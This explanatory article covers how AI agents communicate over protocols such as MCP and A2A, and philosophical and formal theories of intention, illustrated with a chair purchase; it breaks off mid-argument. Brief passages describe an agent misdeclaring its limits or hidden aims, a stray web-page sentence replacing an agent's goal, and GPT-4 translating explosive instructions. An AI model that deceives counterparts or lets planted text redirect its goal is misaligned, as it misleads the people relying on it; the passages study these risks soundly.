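# Intent-centric communication between AI agents

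## What agents send one another and what it leaves out

In intent-centric communication, each AI agent states the outcome it seeks and the limits that outcome must respect. Most agents today instead exchange requests, replies, files and progress reports in a format their developers agreed on beforehand. The format determines how a message is sent and parsed. The sender's goal is usually written in ordinary language somewhere in the message, and the receiving agent has to infer it.

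### Agents, principals and protocols

An agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. In a language-model agent, a large language model makes those choices. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The agent receives a task in words, writes a plan, and acts on it through tools such as a search engine or a database. It then observes the result and repeats the cycle, revising the plan if it failed. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a short snippet that names the tool and specifies the details, typically in JSON, a common text format for labelled data. The surrounding software then runs the tool.

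An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, such as a firm that lets an agent order its furniture. The agent knows what the firm told it and what it can infer, which may leave out much of what the firm cares about.

A protocol is a set of shared rules for the form, order and handling of messages. Sander and colleagues also include the meaning of messages in their definition. The designers of agent languages in the 1990s tried to standardise meaning by labelling each message as an act, such as asking or telling. The protocols that language-model agents use now specify form and order much more thoroughly than meaning. The two best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to work with tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which they use to hand work to other agents.

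### From an agent to a tool

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and its software development kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP's parts. The host is the agent that interacts with the user and chooses the tools. A client attached to the host handles the connection to a server, which provides access to the tool or data. A server can offer tools (functions the agent can run), resources (files or records to read) and prompts (reusable templates for instructing a model).

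Before calling a tool, the client can ask the server what it offers, but it doesn't have to. The model picks a tool and supplies the arguments, and the client sends the request to the server. A sample request from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project calls a tool named "search" with a single argument, the word "otters". Since the version of 28 July 2026, every request has included the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it without a record of earlier requests. By default, the client waits until the server responds (Agentic AI Foundation, *Handle Long-Running MCP Tool Calls with the Tasks Extension*).

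A search request about otters doesn't include the reason for the search, and a search engine can work without it. The omission matters more when a tool does something that is hard to undo. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that books flights. The server can publish a schema, a machine-readable description of the inputs it accepts, and reject a call that lacks a date. But no schema can guarantee that a booking will involve what the caller expects.

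### From one agent to another

Google published A2A in April 2025, and its first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026. It now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that looks after open standards for agents. More than 150 organisations back it, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Backing a standard is easier than using it, however, and Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, counts only 5 of 22 AI firms as users.

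The protocol rests on four objects, which Ghumare, in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*, lists as the agent card, the message, the task and the artifact. They come into play roughly in this order:

1. An agent that offers a service publishes an agent card at a fixed web address. The card gives the agent's name and skills, where to reach it and how to log in.
2. Another agent, the client, reads the card and sends a message. A message consists of parts, and each part holds text, a file, a link or structured data.
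3. The receiving agent answers at once with a message of its own or, if the work will take a while, opens a task with an identifying number.
4. The task passes through a series of states. It starts as "submitted" and then "working", may pause at "input required" or "authentication required", and ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected".
5. Whatever the task produces, such as a document or an order confirmation, comes back as an artifact.

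A2A treats the other agent as opaque. Ghumare explains that the client sees only the other agent's card, the task number and the states the task goes through, not the agent's model, memory, tools or plans. This suits companies that want to cooperate without showing each other how their systems work. It also means that the messages have to include anything the other side needs to know about an agent's purpose.

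A2A's message format has no field for the aim of a request or its limits. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a field-by-field reference to version 1.0, lists eight fields in a message, of which three are required: an identifier, the sender's role (client or server) and the parts. A developer can write the aim into the text or put it in a structured data part, but the two developers then have to agree on what the labels in that part mean. A2A also allows extensions, which an agent can announce on its card and make compulsory for anyone who deals with it. The protocol could therefore carry a declared intent, meaning a statement to others of the outcome sought and the limits on it, but its core doesn't require agents to send one.

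In the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, an earlier account of how tasks begin, the receiving agent "maps the intent of an incoming message to a supported capability". Here, the intent is the receiver's interpretation of the message, which may differ from what the sender meant.

### Forty chairs by Friday

Suppose a firm's agent must get 40 chairs by Friday for at most $6,000, and a supplier's agent will sell them for no less than $4,400. The deal might go as follows over A2A.

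1. The buying agent reads the supplier's card, finds a skill for selling office furniture, and sends a text message that asks for 40 chairs by Friday.
2. The supplier's agent opens a task, moves it to "input required" and asks for the delivery address.
3. The buying agent supplies the address under the same task number.
4. The supplier's agent quotes $5,800, the buying agent offers $5,000, and after another round they settle on $5,400.
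5. The supplier's agent marks the task "completed" and attaches an order confirmation as an artifact.

Every step is valid A2A, and the firm gets its chairs. But the agents never sent each other the $6,000 or $4,400 figures, and their messages don't include how flexible the other terms are. Suppose the supplier has 30 chairs and expects ten more on Monday. If the firm is holding a training day on Friday, 30 chairs are much better than none. If it wants a matching set for a new office, it might prefer to wait for all 40 or buy elsewhere. The supplier's agent can ask what the firm needs or guess. A language model will often guess well, but when it guesses badly, the record of the exchange looks just as orderly.

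Now take the same deal as two declared intents.

| | Buying agent | Supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome sought | The firm has 40 chairs | The supplier has sold 40 chairs |
| Limits | By Friday; total price at most $6,000 | Total price at least $4,400 |

Anyone who reads both columns can see that any total price from $4,400 to $6,000, or $110 to $150 a chair, would satisfy both agents. They can also see that delivering 30 chairs on Friday would not meet the buyer's intent as written. The supplier's agent therefore no longer has to guess about that either, provided the buying agent wrote down what the firm really needs.

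The table also leaves out which price to choose within the $1,600 range, who makes the first offer, and when the two sides are bound. The messages covered at least some of this. "Chairs" remains vague, "by Friday" could refer to dispatch or arrival, and the $6,000 may or may not include delivery. Being so open also puts the buyer at a disadvantage, because a supplier's agent that has read the $6,000 figure has little reason to settle for $5,400. Agents that declare their intents would therefore still need a protocol to carry them and rules for what happens next.

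### How 18 protocols deal with meaning

Agent protocols commonly leave purpose to the text, as A2A and MCP do. Yuan and colleagues surveyed 18 of them and sorted their features into three layers borrowed from human conversation. The communication layer transmits the message, the syntactic layer gives both sides a common format, and the semantic layer is meant to ensure that both sides mean the same thing. The survey illustrates the semantic layer with a request to book a flight to Springfield. The request can arrive intact and correctly formatted without specifying whether the traveller is going to Illinois or Massachusetts, which a human travel agent would ask.

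The survey rates protocols on three features for each layer. A protocol can have explicit support for a feature, partial or implementation-dependent support, or little to none. These are its ratings for MCP, A2A and Agora, a protocol in which agents negotiate in natural language and then write down what they have agreed for reuse.

| Layer and feature | MCP | A2A | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication: transport | explicit | explicit | explicit |
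| Communication: streaming | explicit | explicit | partial |
| Communication: security | partial | explicit | explicit |
| Syntactic: schema | explicit | explicit | explicit |
| Syntactic: lifecycle | partial | explicit | partial |
| Syntactic: error handling | explicit | explicit | partial |
| Semantic: clarification | little or none | explicit | explicit |
| Semantic: shared context | little or none | explicit | explicit |
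| Semantic: verification | little or none | partial | explicit |

Yuan and colleagues found only three protocols, A2A, Agora and PXP, with relatively explicit support for the semantic layer. A protocol from Cisco's AGNTCY project is more typical. It explicitly supports all six features of the lower layers but has little or no support for clarification. When a protocol lacks this support, developers make up for it in the model's prompts, in wrappers (extra code around the agent) or in application-specific logic. Yuan and colleagues count this as a debt because each team builds its own solution, and these solutions don't work together when agents from different teams interact.

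An experiment by Predoaia and colleagues shows one such private solution. They built the same group of agents twice, once on MCP and once on A2A, to turn a plain-language description into a formal software model. A2A was considerably more complex to implement, but it had built-in support for long conversations and task tracking, which the researchers had to write themselves on MCP. In both versions, an additional agent checked whether the finished model matched the description, using a language model that the researchers had given a few examples.

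The survey's scores need careful reading, because Yuan and colleagues drew them mainly from official specifications and stated design goals, and describe the result as an interpretive summary. A2A's good score for clarification means that an agent has a proper way to ask questions. In *A2A protocol*, a worked example on Google's developer forum, a booking agent pauses a flight task to ask how many people are travelling. A program can easily detect that a number is missing. The Springfield case is harder because nothing is missing, and whether the agent stops to ask depends on the model rather than the protocol. MCP's low score now seems a little harsh, because its July 2026 version has an extension for long-running calls that lets a server request further input partway through. Neither point much weakens the main finding, since a way to ask questions is still far less than a shared statement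 of what would count as success.

Yuan and colleagues write that such a statement would contain the goal state, the parts of the system that an agent may read or change, and a test of success that a machine can apply. That is close to a declared intent. Agora already has something similar, since the documents its agents agree on can record a task's purpose and conditions of success.

### Is it clear, is it authorised, is it true?

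Writing the intent down makes it possible to evaluate, and the intent can fail in three separate ways.

Writing messages in natural language gives agents great flexibility, as Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) note in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, but it brings back the misunderstandings that older formal languages were meant to prevent. Using numbers helps prevent some of them. A price of $6,000 is clear, though two agents may well disagree about whether it includes delivery.

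A message may be clear and still lack authority. The supplier's agent may reasonably wonder whether the firm allowed its agent to spend $6,000 on chairs. Version 1.0 of A2A introduced signed agent cards, which let a client check whose agent it is dealing with. But a card describes an agent in general, not what its principal has approved on a given day. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at the cloud data company Eon report that the protocol also does not carry the identity of the person who is asking. Digitally signed mandates address this problem by recording what a principal has authorised.

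A declaration of intent may be clear, authorised and false. The buying agent could declare a false limit of $5,000 in the hope of a better price, or pursue an aim it has not declared. It could also report its aim honestly but have misunderstood what the firm wanted. Because A2A hides each agent's internal workings from the other, each can only compare the other's declaration with its later actions, which may reveal little. If the supplier's agent declares a minimum of $5,000 and then sells at $4,600, the buyer learns that the minimum was not real. But if it sells at $5,000, the declaration looks true even if the agent would have accepted $600 less.

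## What counts as an intent

A supplier's agent that declares a minimum of $5,000 when it would accept $4,400 has misreported its intention. Whether anyone can show this depends on what an intention is, and philosophers and computer scientists have given several incompatible answers. People also use "intent" loosely for several related things, which the example of the chair purchase helps to distinguish.

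| Term | Definition | In the chair purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | An inclination towards an outcome, which the holder may never act on | The firm would like better chairs, and would also like to spend nothing |
| Preference | A ranking of one outcome above another | The firm would rather have 30 chairs on Friday than 40 on Monday |
| Goal | An outcome towards which an agent currently directs its behaviour | The buying agent is looking for 40 chairs |
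| Plan | A set of steps that would lead to an outcome, whether or not anyone has adopted it | Ask three suppliers for quotes, then order from the cheapest |
| Intention | What an agent is actually set on bringing about, whether or not it has told anyone | The buying agent has settled on 40 chairs by Friday and fits its other purchases around that |
| Instruction | A message in which one party tells another what to do or achieve | The firm tells its agent to get the chairs for at most $6,000 |
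| Declared intent, or intent for short | A statement to others of the outcome sought and the limits on it | The buying agent tells suppliers that it seeks 40 chairs by Friday for at most $6,000 |

Instructions and declared intents are messages, while everything else in the table can exist even if no one communicates it. An agent can receive an instruction without adopting it, and it can declare an intent that matches none of its intentions.

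### Intention as a settled plan

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three uses of the word. Someone may intend to order chairs tomorrow, order them with the intention of furnishing an office, or order them intentionally rather than by pressing the wrong button. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks an account of intention should start with intentions about the future. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) points out that people settle on plans in advance, sometimes choosing between options they find equally attractive. Settling on a plan lets them coordinate their actions over time and with other people's. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as elements of such plans, which are usually partial and need filling in later.

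Once the buying agent has decided to buy 40 chairs by Friday, it has to work out how to do so, such as which supplier and delivery slot to use. It has to turn down anything that would make the purchase impossible, such as a set of desks that would use up the budget. And it shouldn't reconsider that decision each time a new catalogue arrives.

Desires don't constrain an agent in this way. Bratman could rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, knowing he had time for only one. Intending to do both would be irrational, because an agent should be able to carry out all of its intentions together if its beliefs are true.

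This demand for consistency means that someone can do a thing intentionally without having intended to do it. Bratman illustrates this with a player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in both. Each target is hard to hit, and the player knows that the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both. Suppose the player hits target 1 through skill. The player hit it intentionally, but can't have intended to hit it, because by the same reasoning the player would also have intended to hit target 2, and the two intentions would clash. The player intended to try for each target.

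A buying agent might bargain with two suppliers over a single order of 40 chairs. On Bratman's account, it intends to get the chairs and to try both suppliers, but it doesn't yet intend to buy from either. It would therefore be false for the agent to tell either supplier "I intend to buy from you", but it could truthfully tell both "I seek 40 chairs by Friday".

The philosopher Hugh McCann objected that Bratman posits too many intention-like states. One could instead let the player intend to hit both targets and treat consistency as a rule with exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a dilemma about why anyone should stick to a plan. If deciding to do something were itself a reason to do it, a bad decision could supply the extra reason needed to justify it. If it isn't a reason, a worthwhile habit of sticking to plans can still lead to irrational acts on particular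 days. The dilemma seems less troubling for a purchasing agent than for a theory of rationality, since a designer may accept an occasional poor purchase in exchange for an agent whose behaviour others can plan around.

### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, turned much of Bratman's account into formal logic. They built intention out of choice and commitment, and their main building block is the persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, write it as follows, with CHOOSE where the 1990 paper had GOAL:

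```
(P-GOAL x p)  ≡  (CHOOSE x (LATER p))
               ∧ (BEL x ¬p)
               ∧ (BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p))
                         ¬(CHOOSE x (LATER p)))
```

- `P-GOAL x p` means that agent x has p as a persistent goal, where p is a condition such as "the firm has 40 chairs". The sign `≡` means that the left side holds exactly when the right side does, and `∧` means "and".
- `CHOOSE x (LATER p)` means that p is false now and becomes true later in every future the agent has chosen to aim for. The agent can choose only among futures that it believes possible.
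- `BEL x ¬p` means that the agent believes p is not yet true.
- `(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)` means that the agent believes either that p is now true or that it never will be.
- `BEFORE` ties these two beliefs to giving up. If the agent ever stops choosing p, it must first have come to believe that p was achieved or impossible.

An agent intends an action, then, if it has a persistent goal of having done the action right after believing it was about to do it. To intend an outcome, the agent must have believed that something it could do would bring the outcome about, and must have accepted the particular course it took. These conditions exclude lucky accidents. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him gets so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he didn't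 intend to kill him that way.

An agent with a strictly persistent goal may keep pursuing something its client no longer wants. If the firm cancels its training day while the chairs are still for sale and haven't arrived, the buying agent has neither of the beliefs that would let it stop. Cohen and Levesque therefore let an agent hold a goal relative to some other belief or goal, including a belief about what another agent intends. The buying agent can then drop the purchase when it learns that the firm no longer wants it. In *Modeling Rational Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) treat intention as a basic notion alongside belief and desire, and leave the rule for dropping it to the designer. One of their agents drops an intention only on success, another also does so when success looks impossible, and a third does so whenever the outcome is no longer among its goals.

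Creel and colleagues describe three faults that the computer scientist Munindar Singh found in the 1990 logic. Under certain assumptions, the logic implies that an agent's persistent goal will come true even if the agent does nothing about it. It also implies that an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because the agent would need the goal of having done what it knows it has just done. Finally, an agent can't pursue two intentions at once without knowing beforehand how the steps will interleave. Creel and colleagues repair the second fault by tying each action to an expected result. For example, a lumberjack who swings an axe twice intends a deeper cut the second time. The repair would also work for a buyer that places two identical orders for 20 chairs, provided it expects each order to add 20 to the total.

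### Meaning something and wanting something from it

Sending a message involves a special kind of intention, which Paul Grice described in *Meaning* (1957). On Grice's account, a speaker who means something by an utterance intends the hearer to respond in some way, for instance by believing something. The speaker also intends the hearer to recognise that intention, and to respond partly because of recognising it.

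Suppose a supplier leaves an old price list where a buying agent is sure to find it, hoping the agent will think the supplier's prices are low. The supplier hasn't told the agent anything, because it doesn't want anyone to notice that it is trying to create this belief. If it instead sends the message "our chairs cost $120", it wants the agent to recognize what it is trying to communicate.

The aim of a message is separate from its content. The supplier may send its price to win the order, to clear a warehouse or to find out whether the buyer will haggle, and a buyer who fully understands the price may not know which. Speech-act theory, the study of how people do things by talking, makes a similar distinction. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, distinguish the type of an utterance, such as telling or asking, from the effect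 the speaker hopes it will have, which also depends on the hearer.

Grice's definition is demanding because the speaker must have an intention about how someone else will interpret that same intention. A language-model agent might have something like this when it words an offer so that the other side can't misunderstand it. A server that automatically replies "request received" almost certainly doesn't, but the client still learns something from the reply.

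### What the agent would have done anyway

Another family of definitions starts from cause and effect. Alice waters her plants. If they were certain to grow whatever she did, she wouldn't bother, so growth is what she intends. This is the opening example of Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, who define the intention with which an agent acts. They built on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, whose core condition looks like this in simplified form:

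```
EU(a)  ≤  EU(b, with O fixed as a would have left it)
```

Here a is the action the agent took, b is an alternative and O is a set of outcomes. EU stands for expected utility, the value of the possible results, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. If b's EU becomes at least as high as a's when the agent is guaranteed O either way, then O was the agent's reason for choosing a. O must also be minimal, which excludes outcomes that made no difference.

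Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man choosing between two jobs. Either job pays $1,000, which is worth 5 units to him, and requires effort that subtracts 1 unit. The first would also impress his girlfriend, worth 3, and the second would please his parents, worth 2. He takes the first job, for a total of 7. Taking no job is worth 0. It would be worth 5 if he got the money anyway, 3 if he impressed his girlfriend anyway, and 8 if both happened anyway. Only 8 exceeds 7, so relative to taking no job, he intended both to get the money and to impress her. The second job is worth 6, but it would be worth 9 if he were sure to impress his girlfriend either way, so relative to the second job, he intended only to impress her.

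So the answer depends on which alternatives the analyst compares. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this and say that people may disagree about the right model. As a result, two honest auditors could examine the same purchase and report different intentions.

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 rule, an agent that intends to affect something intends the best result it thought possible. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends a cure, even if the patient dies. The rule also implies that anyone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that "hopes" would be the better word. Ward and colleagues found a more serious problem. Suppose an algorithm earns a reward when a user watches its videos, and earns the most when the user happens to fall asleep with the app running. Under the 2018 rule, the algorithm intends the user to "watch"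 only by falling asleep, which it can't influence. Ward and colleagues instead check each set of circumstances separately, and count an outcome as intended only where the agent's choice affected it in the agent's own model of the world.

They also offer a version of the test that doesn't require looking inside the agent. An observer guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. In one example, an agent learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin always lay at the far right. When researchers put the coin right in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had never intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it. Ward and colleagues proved that the two versions of the test give the same result for an agent that always acts optimally,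 however its surroundings change, and that changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so, but few real systems meet those conditions.

### Four hard cases

Under the causal definitions, an agent can foresee a side effect without intending it. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it. Cohen and Levesque also aimed to exclude side effects from what an agent intends. In a lecture example from Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2016), a patient who intends to visit the dentist and expects pain need not intend the pain. Creel and colleagues note that neither the original logic nor their own fully solves the problem of side effects.

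Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on how finely the analyst describes it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one person will stop it before it reaches five others. If the analyst models the collision and the death as separate events, the person intended only the collision, but if they are modeled as one event, the person intended the death too. Law and ordinary speech are often stricter about side effects than these definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a worker who keeps pumping water into a house after learning that the water is poisoned. The worker poisons the household intentionally, without intending to. Naming the outcome a buying agent seeks won't rule out unwelcome ways of reaching it, so the limits have to exclude them.

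A principal may not have settled its aim. For example, the firm may not have decided whether it would rather have 30 chairs on Friday or 40 on Monday. Bratman's account handles this case well because plans are partial, so the firm can intend to buy chairs while leaving the rest open. The causal definitions need a value for each outcome, and here those values may not exist. If the agent picks "40 by Friday" itself, that becomes the agent's intention. Its declaration would then be sincere, meaning that it matches the agent's own intention, but the firm would have no settled wish for it to match.

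**An agent can pass on an aim it doesn't share.** In Labrou and Finin's *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, an agent asks a broker a question, and the broker finds another agent to answer it. The broker wraps the answer in a "forward" message, so the first agent can't conclude that the broker believes it. Aims need similar treatment. Suppose a broker earns a fee for passing on a firm's request for chairs. It wouldn't send the request if the supplier already had it, so it intends to deliver the message. But if it cared only about its fee, it would send the request even if the firm had already found chairs elsewhere. The request can accurately state the firm's aim even though the broker doesn't share it, so a declaration should name the party whose aim it is.

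**GPT-4's aim changes with its prompt.** Ward and colleagues tried the outside test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. They instructed it to make the user say "banana" once. Asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned bananas, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended to elicit "banana", not "apple", but only because a prompt had given it that goal.

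A model that adopts any goal in its prompt doesn't look much like Bratman's planner, because a new prompt can make it drop a goal that is neither achieved nor impossible. It looks more like one if the prompt counts as part of the agent. That seems reasonable for a purchase that runs under the same instructions from start to finish, but less so if a stray sentence on a supplier's web page can replace the goal halfway through.

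It is also hard to write a prompt that secures an outcome without changing anything else. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence also named the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the text at first, or that the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm. These were single exchanges, and the researchers judged for themselves whether a reply had changed in meaning, so the exchanges illustrate the method more than they measure GPT-4.

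### Inner states and outward behaviour

Bratman, Grice, and Cohen and Levesque define intention by an agent's internal state. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do too, since their condition takes the agent's beliefs and values as inputs. Only the external test from Ward and colleagues relies solely on the agent's behaviour.

Nobody can look up the inner states of an arbitrary program. Vieira and colleagues give the example of an old piece of software inside a wrapper that lets it exchange messages with agents. There is no precise sense in which that software believes or intends anything, so nobody can check whether it follows a rule that permits a message only when the sender has a certain belief or intention. This is less of a problem for programs with a suitable design. In AgentSpeak, a programming language for agents, beliefs and plans are explicit parts of the program, so Vieira and colleagues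 could define exactly what a message does to them. Language models have no such labelled parts, so their inner states are also hard to check. Agent languages that took their definitions from Cohen and Levesque had the same problem.

The behavioural test avoids that problem but attributes intentions to too many systems. A thermostat switches off the heating if sunshine has already warmed the room, so by this test it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it suits a system better the more the system behaves like a rational agent. Philosophers usually want a sharper distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action distinguishes goal-directed activity, such as a spider's, from fuller action, in which an agent is aware of its aim. The test also requires an observer to rerun the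 situation with the outcome already guaranteed and to see the situation as the agent does, which a supplier halfway through a sale can rarely do.

The behavioural definition is still the most useful of these for an outside party that wants to predict what an agent will do, because it at least describes an experiment. Bratman's account also addresses whether the agent will still have the same aim later, which the experiment leaves out.

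### Four things that agent designers call "intent"

None of these definitions settles what a field labelled "intent" should contain. Designers use the word in at least four ways.

| Sense | Example | What the other side can rely on, if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A planned action | The agent is about to order 40 chairs from this supplier | An order will arrive unless the plan changes |
| A sought outcome | The firm has 40 chairs by Friday for at most $6,000 | Any offer within those limits will do |
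| The purpose of a message | The agent is writing to get a quote | A price is a useful reply |
| A signed authorisation | The firm has signed permission for its agent to spend up to $6,000 on chairs | The agent may make the purchase |

AgentSpeak has the first sense built in, since its agents carry out what Vieira and colleagues call intended plans. They use the third sense when they write that the label on a message in KQML, an agent language from the 1990s, identifies "the intent of the message sender". A2A's documentation also refers to the intent of an incoming message, but there the receiver works it out. A declared intent is a desired outcome and the limits on it, which designers can write as conditions that any acceptable result has to meet.

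The four often change at different times. If the supplier runs out of chairs, the buying agent drops its planned order but still seeks 40 chairs by Friday. If the firm cancels its training day, the agent should stop seeking them, although the signed permission may remain valid for another week. If a supplier mistakes a quote request for a planned order, it may set aside 40 chairs for a buyer that only wanted the price.

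## Meaning from private intentions or from public commitments

If a buyer only wants a price but the supplier sets aside 40 chairs, the supplier has misread the purpose of the buyer's message. In the 1990s, designers of agent languages tried to prevent such mistakes by labeling each message with its purpose, chosen from a fixed list and kept separate from the message's content. They first defined each label by what the sender believes and intends. Many researchers later preferred definitions based on what one agent owes another, which outsiders can check.

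### Doing things by speaking

The labels come from speech-act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in the 1950s and John Searle developed in the 1960s. In this theory, speaking can be a way of acting, as when a registrar changes a couple's legal status by pronouncing them married. Singh explains the theory's main distinction in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* with a request to open a window. The locution is the wording, which may be direct or only a hint. The illocution is the act the speaker performs with those words, here a request. The perlocution is the effect on the listener, who may or may not open the window.

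*Semantic Web Technology for Agent Communication Protocols* (Berges, Bermúdez and colleagues, 2008) uses Searle's five classes of illocutions as the top level of a catalogue of agent messages.

| Class | What the speaker does | In the chair purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | Says that something is so | "We have 40 chairs in stock" |
| Directive | Tries to get the hearer to do something | "Send us a quote for 40 chairs" |
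| Commissive | Takes on a course of action | "We will deliver by Friday" |
| Expressive | Expresses an attitude | "We are sorry about the delay" |
| Declarative | Makes something so by saying it | "This order is closed" |

People usually work out the illocution from the wording and the situation. In an agent language, the sender states it in a label called a performative, such as "inform" or "request". The language's designers still have to decide when an agent may use each label and what the receiver may conclude from it.

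Research on automated planning supplied a model for this. In 1979, Cohen and Perrault described speech acts the way a planning program describes any other action, by what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) give Cohen and Perrault's conditions for a request. The speaker must believe that the hearer can do the action, that the hearer believes this too, and that the speaker wants the action done. Afterwards, the hearer believes that the speaker holds this last belief, but hasn't yet agreed to do anything.

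### KQML

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a US defence research programme on sharing knowledge between programs. A KQML message consists of a performative and some labelled fields. In an example from Labrou and Finin, agent A uses the performative "ask-if" to ask agent B whether Adam and Eve were spouses. The fields give the sender, the receiver, the question, the language the question is written in (Prolog), the vocabulary that defines its terms (one for biblical genealogy), and an identifier for B to quote in its reply.

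KQML's performatives at first had no formal definitions, so developers interpreted them in different ways and the language split into dialects. Labrou and Finin tried to fix this by stating, for each performative, what must be true of both agents before the message, what is true of them afterwards, and when the exchange is complete. In Vieira and colleagues' version of "tell", the sender must believe the content and know that the receiver wants to know whether the sender believes it. The receiver must intend to find out. Afterwards, the receiver knows that the sender believes the content, and the sender knows that the receiver knows this, but the receiver need not believe the content itself.

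These conditions are strict. A supplier couldn't "tell" a buyer about a price cut unless it knew that the buyer wanted the supplier's view of the price. To send "ask-if", an agent must know that the recipient intends to process the question, so the recipient normally has to advertise first that it takes such questions.

Labrou and Finin defined belief fairly concretely, saying that an agent believes a statement if the statement is true, or can be proved true, for that agent. They adopted no formal theory of wanting or intending and thought any existing one would do. They described all these mental terms as only a way of viewing the agent, and their account gave developers no way to tell whether a particular program intended something.

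### FIPA-ACL

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, gave its agent communication language, FIPA-ACL, a full logic of belief, uncertainty and intention. Intention in this logic is close to Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal. The standard (FIPA, 2002) defines 22 communicative acts, building them from four basic ones: inform, request, confirm and disconfirm.

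Each definition has two parts. The feasibility preconditions (FP) must hold before an agent sends the message, and the rational effect (RE) is what the sender aims to bring about. For "inform", with sender i, receiver j and any statement φ, they are:

```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
  FP:  B_i φ  ∧  ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
  RE:  B_j φ
```

- `B_i φ` means that i believes φ, and `¬` means "not".
- `Bif_j φ` means that j either believes φ or believes that φ is false.
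- `Uif_j φ` means that j is unsure about φ but leans one way or the other.

Agent i may inform agent j of φ only if i believes φ and doesn't believe that j already has a view on it, whether firm or tentative. By sending the message, i aims to make j believe φ. If i thinks that j leans towards φ but is unsure, i should use "confirm". If i believes φ is false and thinks that j believes it or leans towards it, i should use "disconfirm".

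For "request", a stands for an action:

```
<i, request(j, a)>
  FP:  FP(a)[i\j]  ∧  B_i Agent(j, a)  ∧  ¬B_i I_j Done(a)
  RE:  Done(a)
```

- `FP(a)[i\j]` stands for whichever preconditions of a concern i's own attitudes. If a is simply "j tells i the price", there are none.
- `B_i Agent(j, a)` means that i believes j is the agent that would carry out a.
- `¬B_i I_j Done(a)` means that i doesn't believe j already intends to get a done.

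Agent i may request action a from agent j if i has the attitudes that a requires of i, believes that j would be the one to do it, and doesn't believe that j already intends to do it. By sending the message, i aims to get a done.

An annex to the same document has a stricter final condition, which requires i to positively believe that j has no persistent goal of doing a. A buyer who doesn't know whether the supplier is already preparing a quote may ask for one under the main text, but not under the annex.

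The rational effect is only the sender's aim. The receiver may ignore a request, and it decides whether to believe the content of an "inform" based on how much it trusts the sender. FIPA still lets the receiver of an "inform" conclude that the sender believes the content and wants the receiver to believe it too.

FIPA builds its negotiation messages from these parts. An agent that "agrees" to do something informs the other agent that it intends to do it once some condition holds. An agent that "proposes" to do something informs the other agent that it will intend to do it if the other wants it done and the condition holds. A supplier that agrees to deliver 40 chairs by Friday is therefore reporting its state of mind. If it meant to deliver when it agreed but changed its mind on Thursday, its message still met all of FIPA's conditions for "agree".

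FIPA seems to have felt the need for something stronger than private intentions. Its description of "request-when", which asks an agent to act as soon as some condition comes true, says the receiver should either refuse or take on a commitment that persists until someone discharges or cancels it. But the formula that defines "request-when" contains only the sender's report of what it intends the receiver to do, without any commitment by the receiver.

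### Singh's argument

Singh had attacked definitions of this kind in 1998, while FIPA was still working on its standard. His targets were KQML and Arcol, the France Télécom language on which FIPA based its own. The argument runs as follows:

1. A standard for agent messages must be testable. If an interaction breaks down, someone must be able to find out which agent broke the rules.
2. A test can only use public facts, which someone other than the agent can establish.
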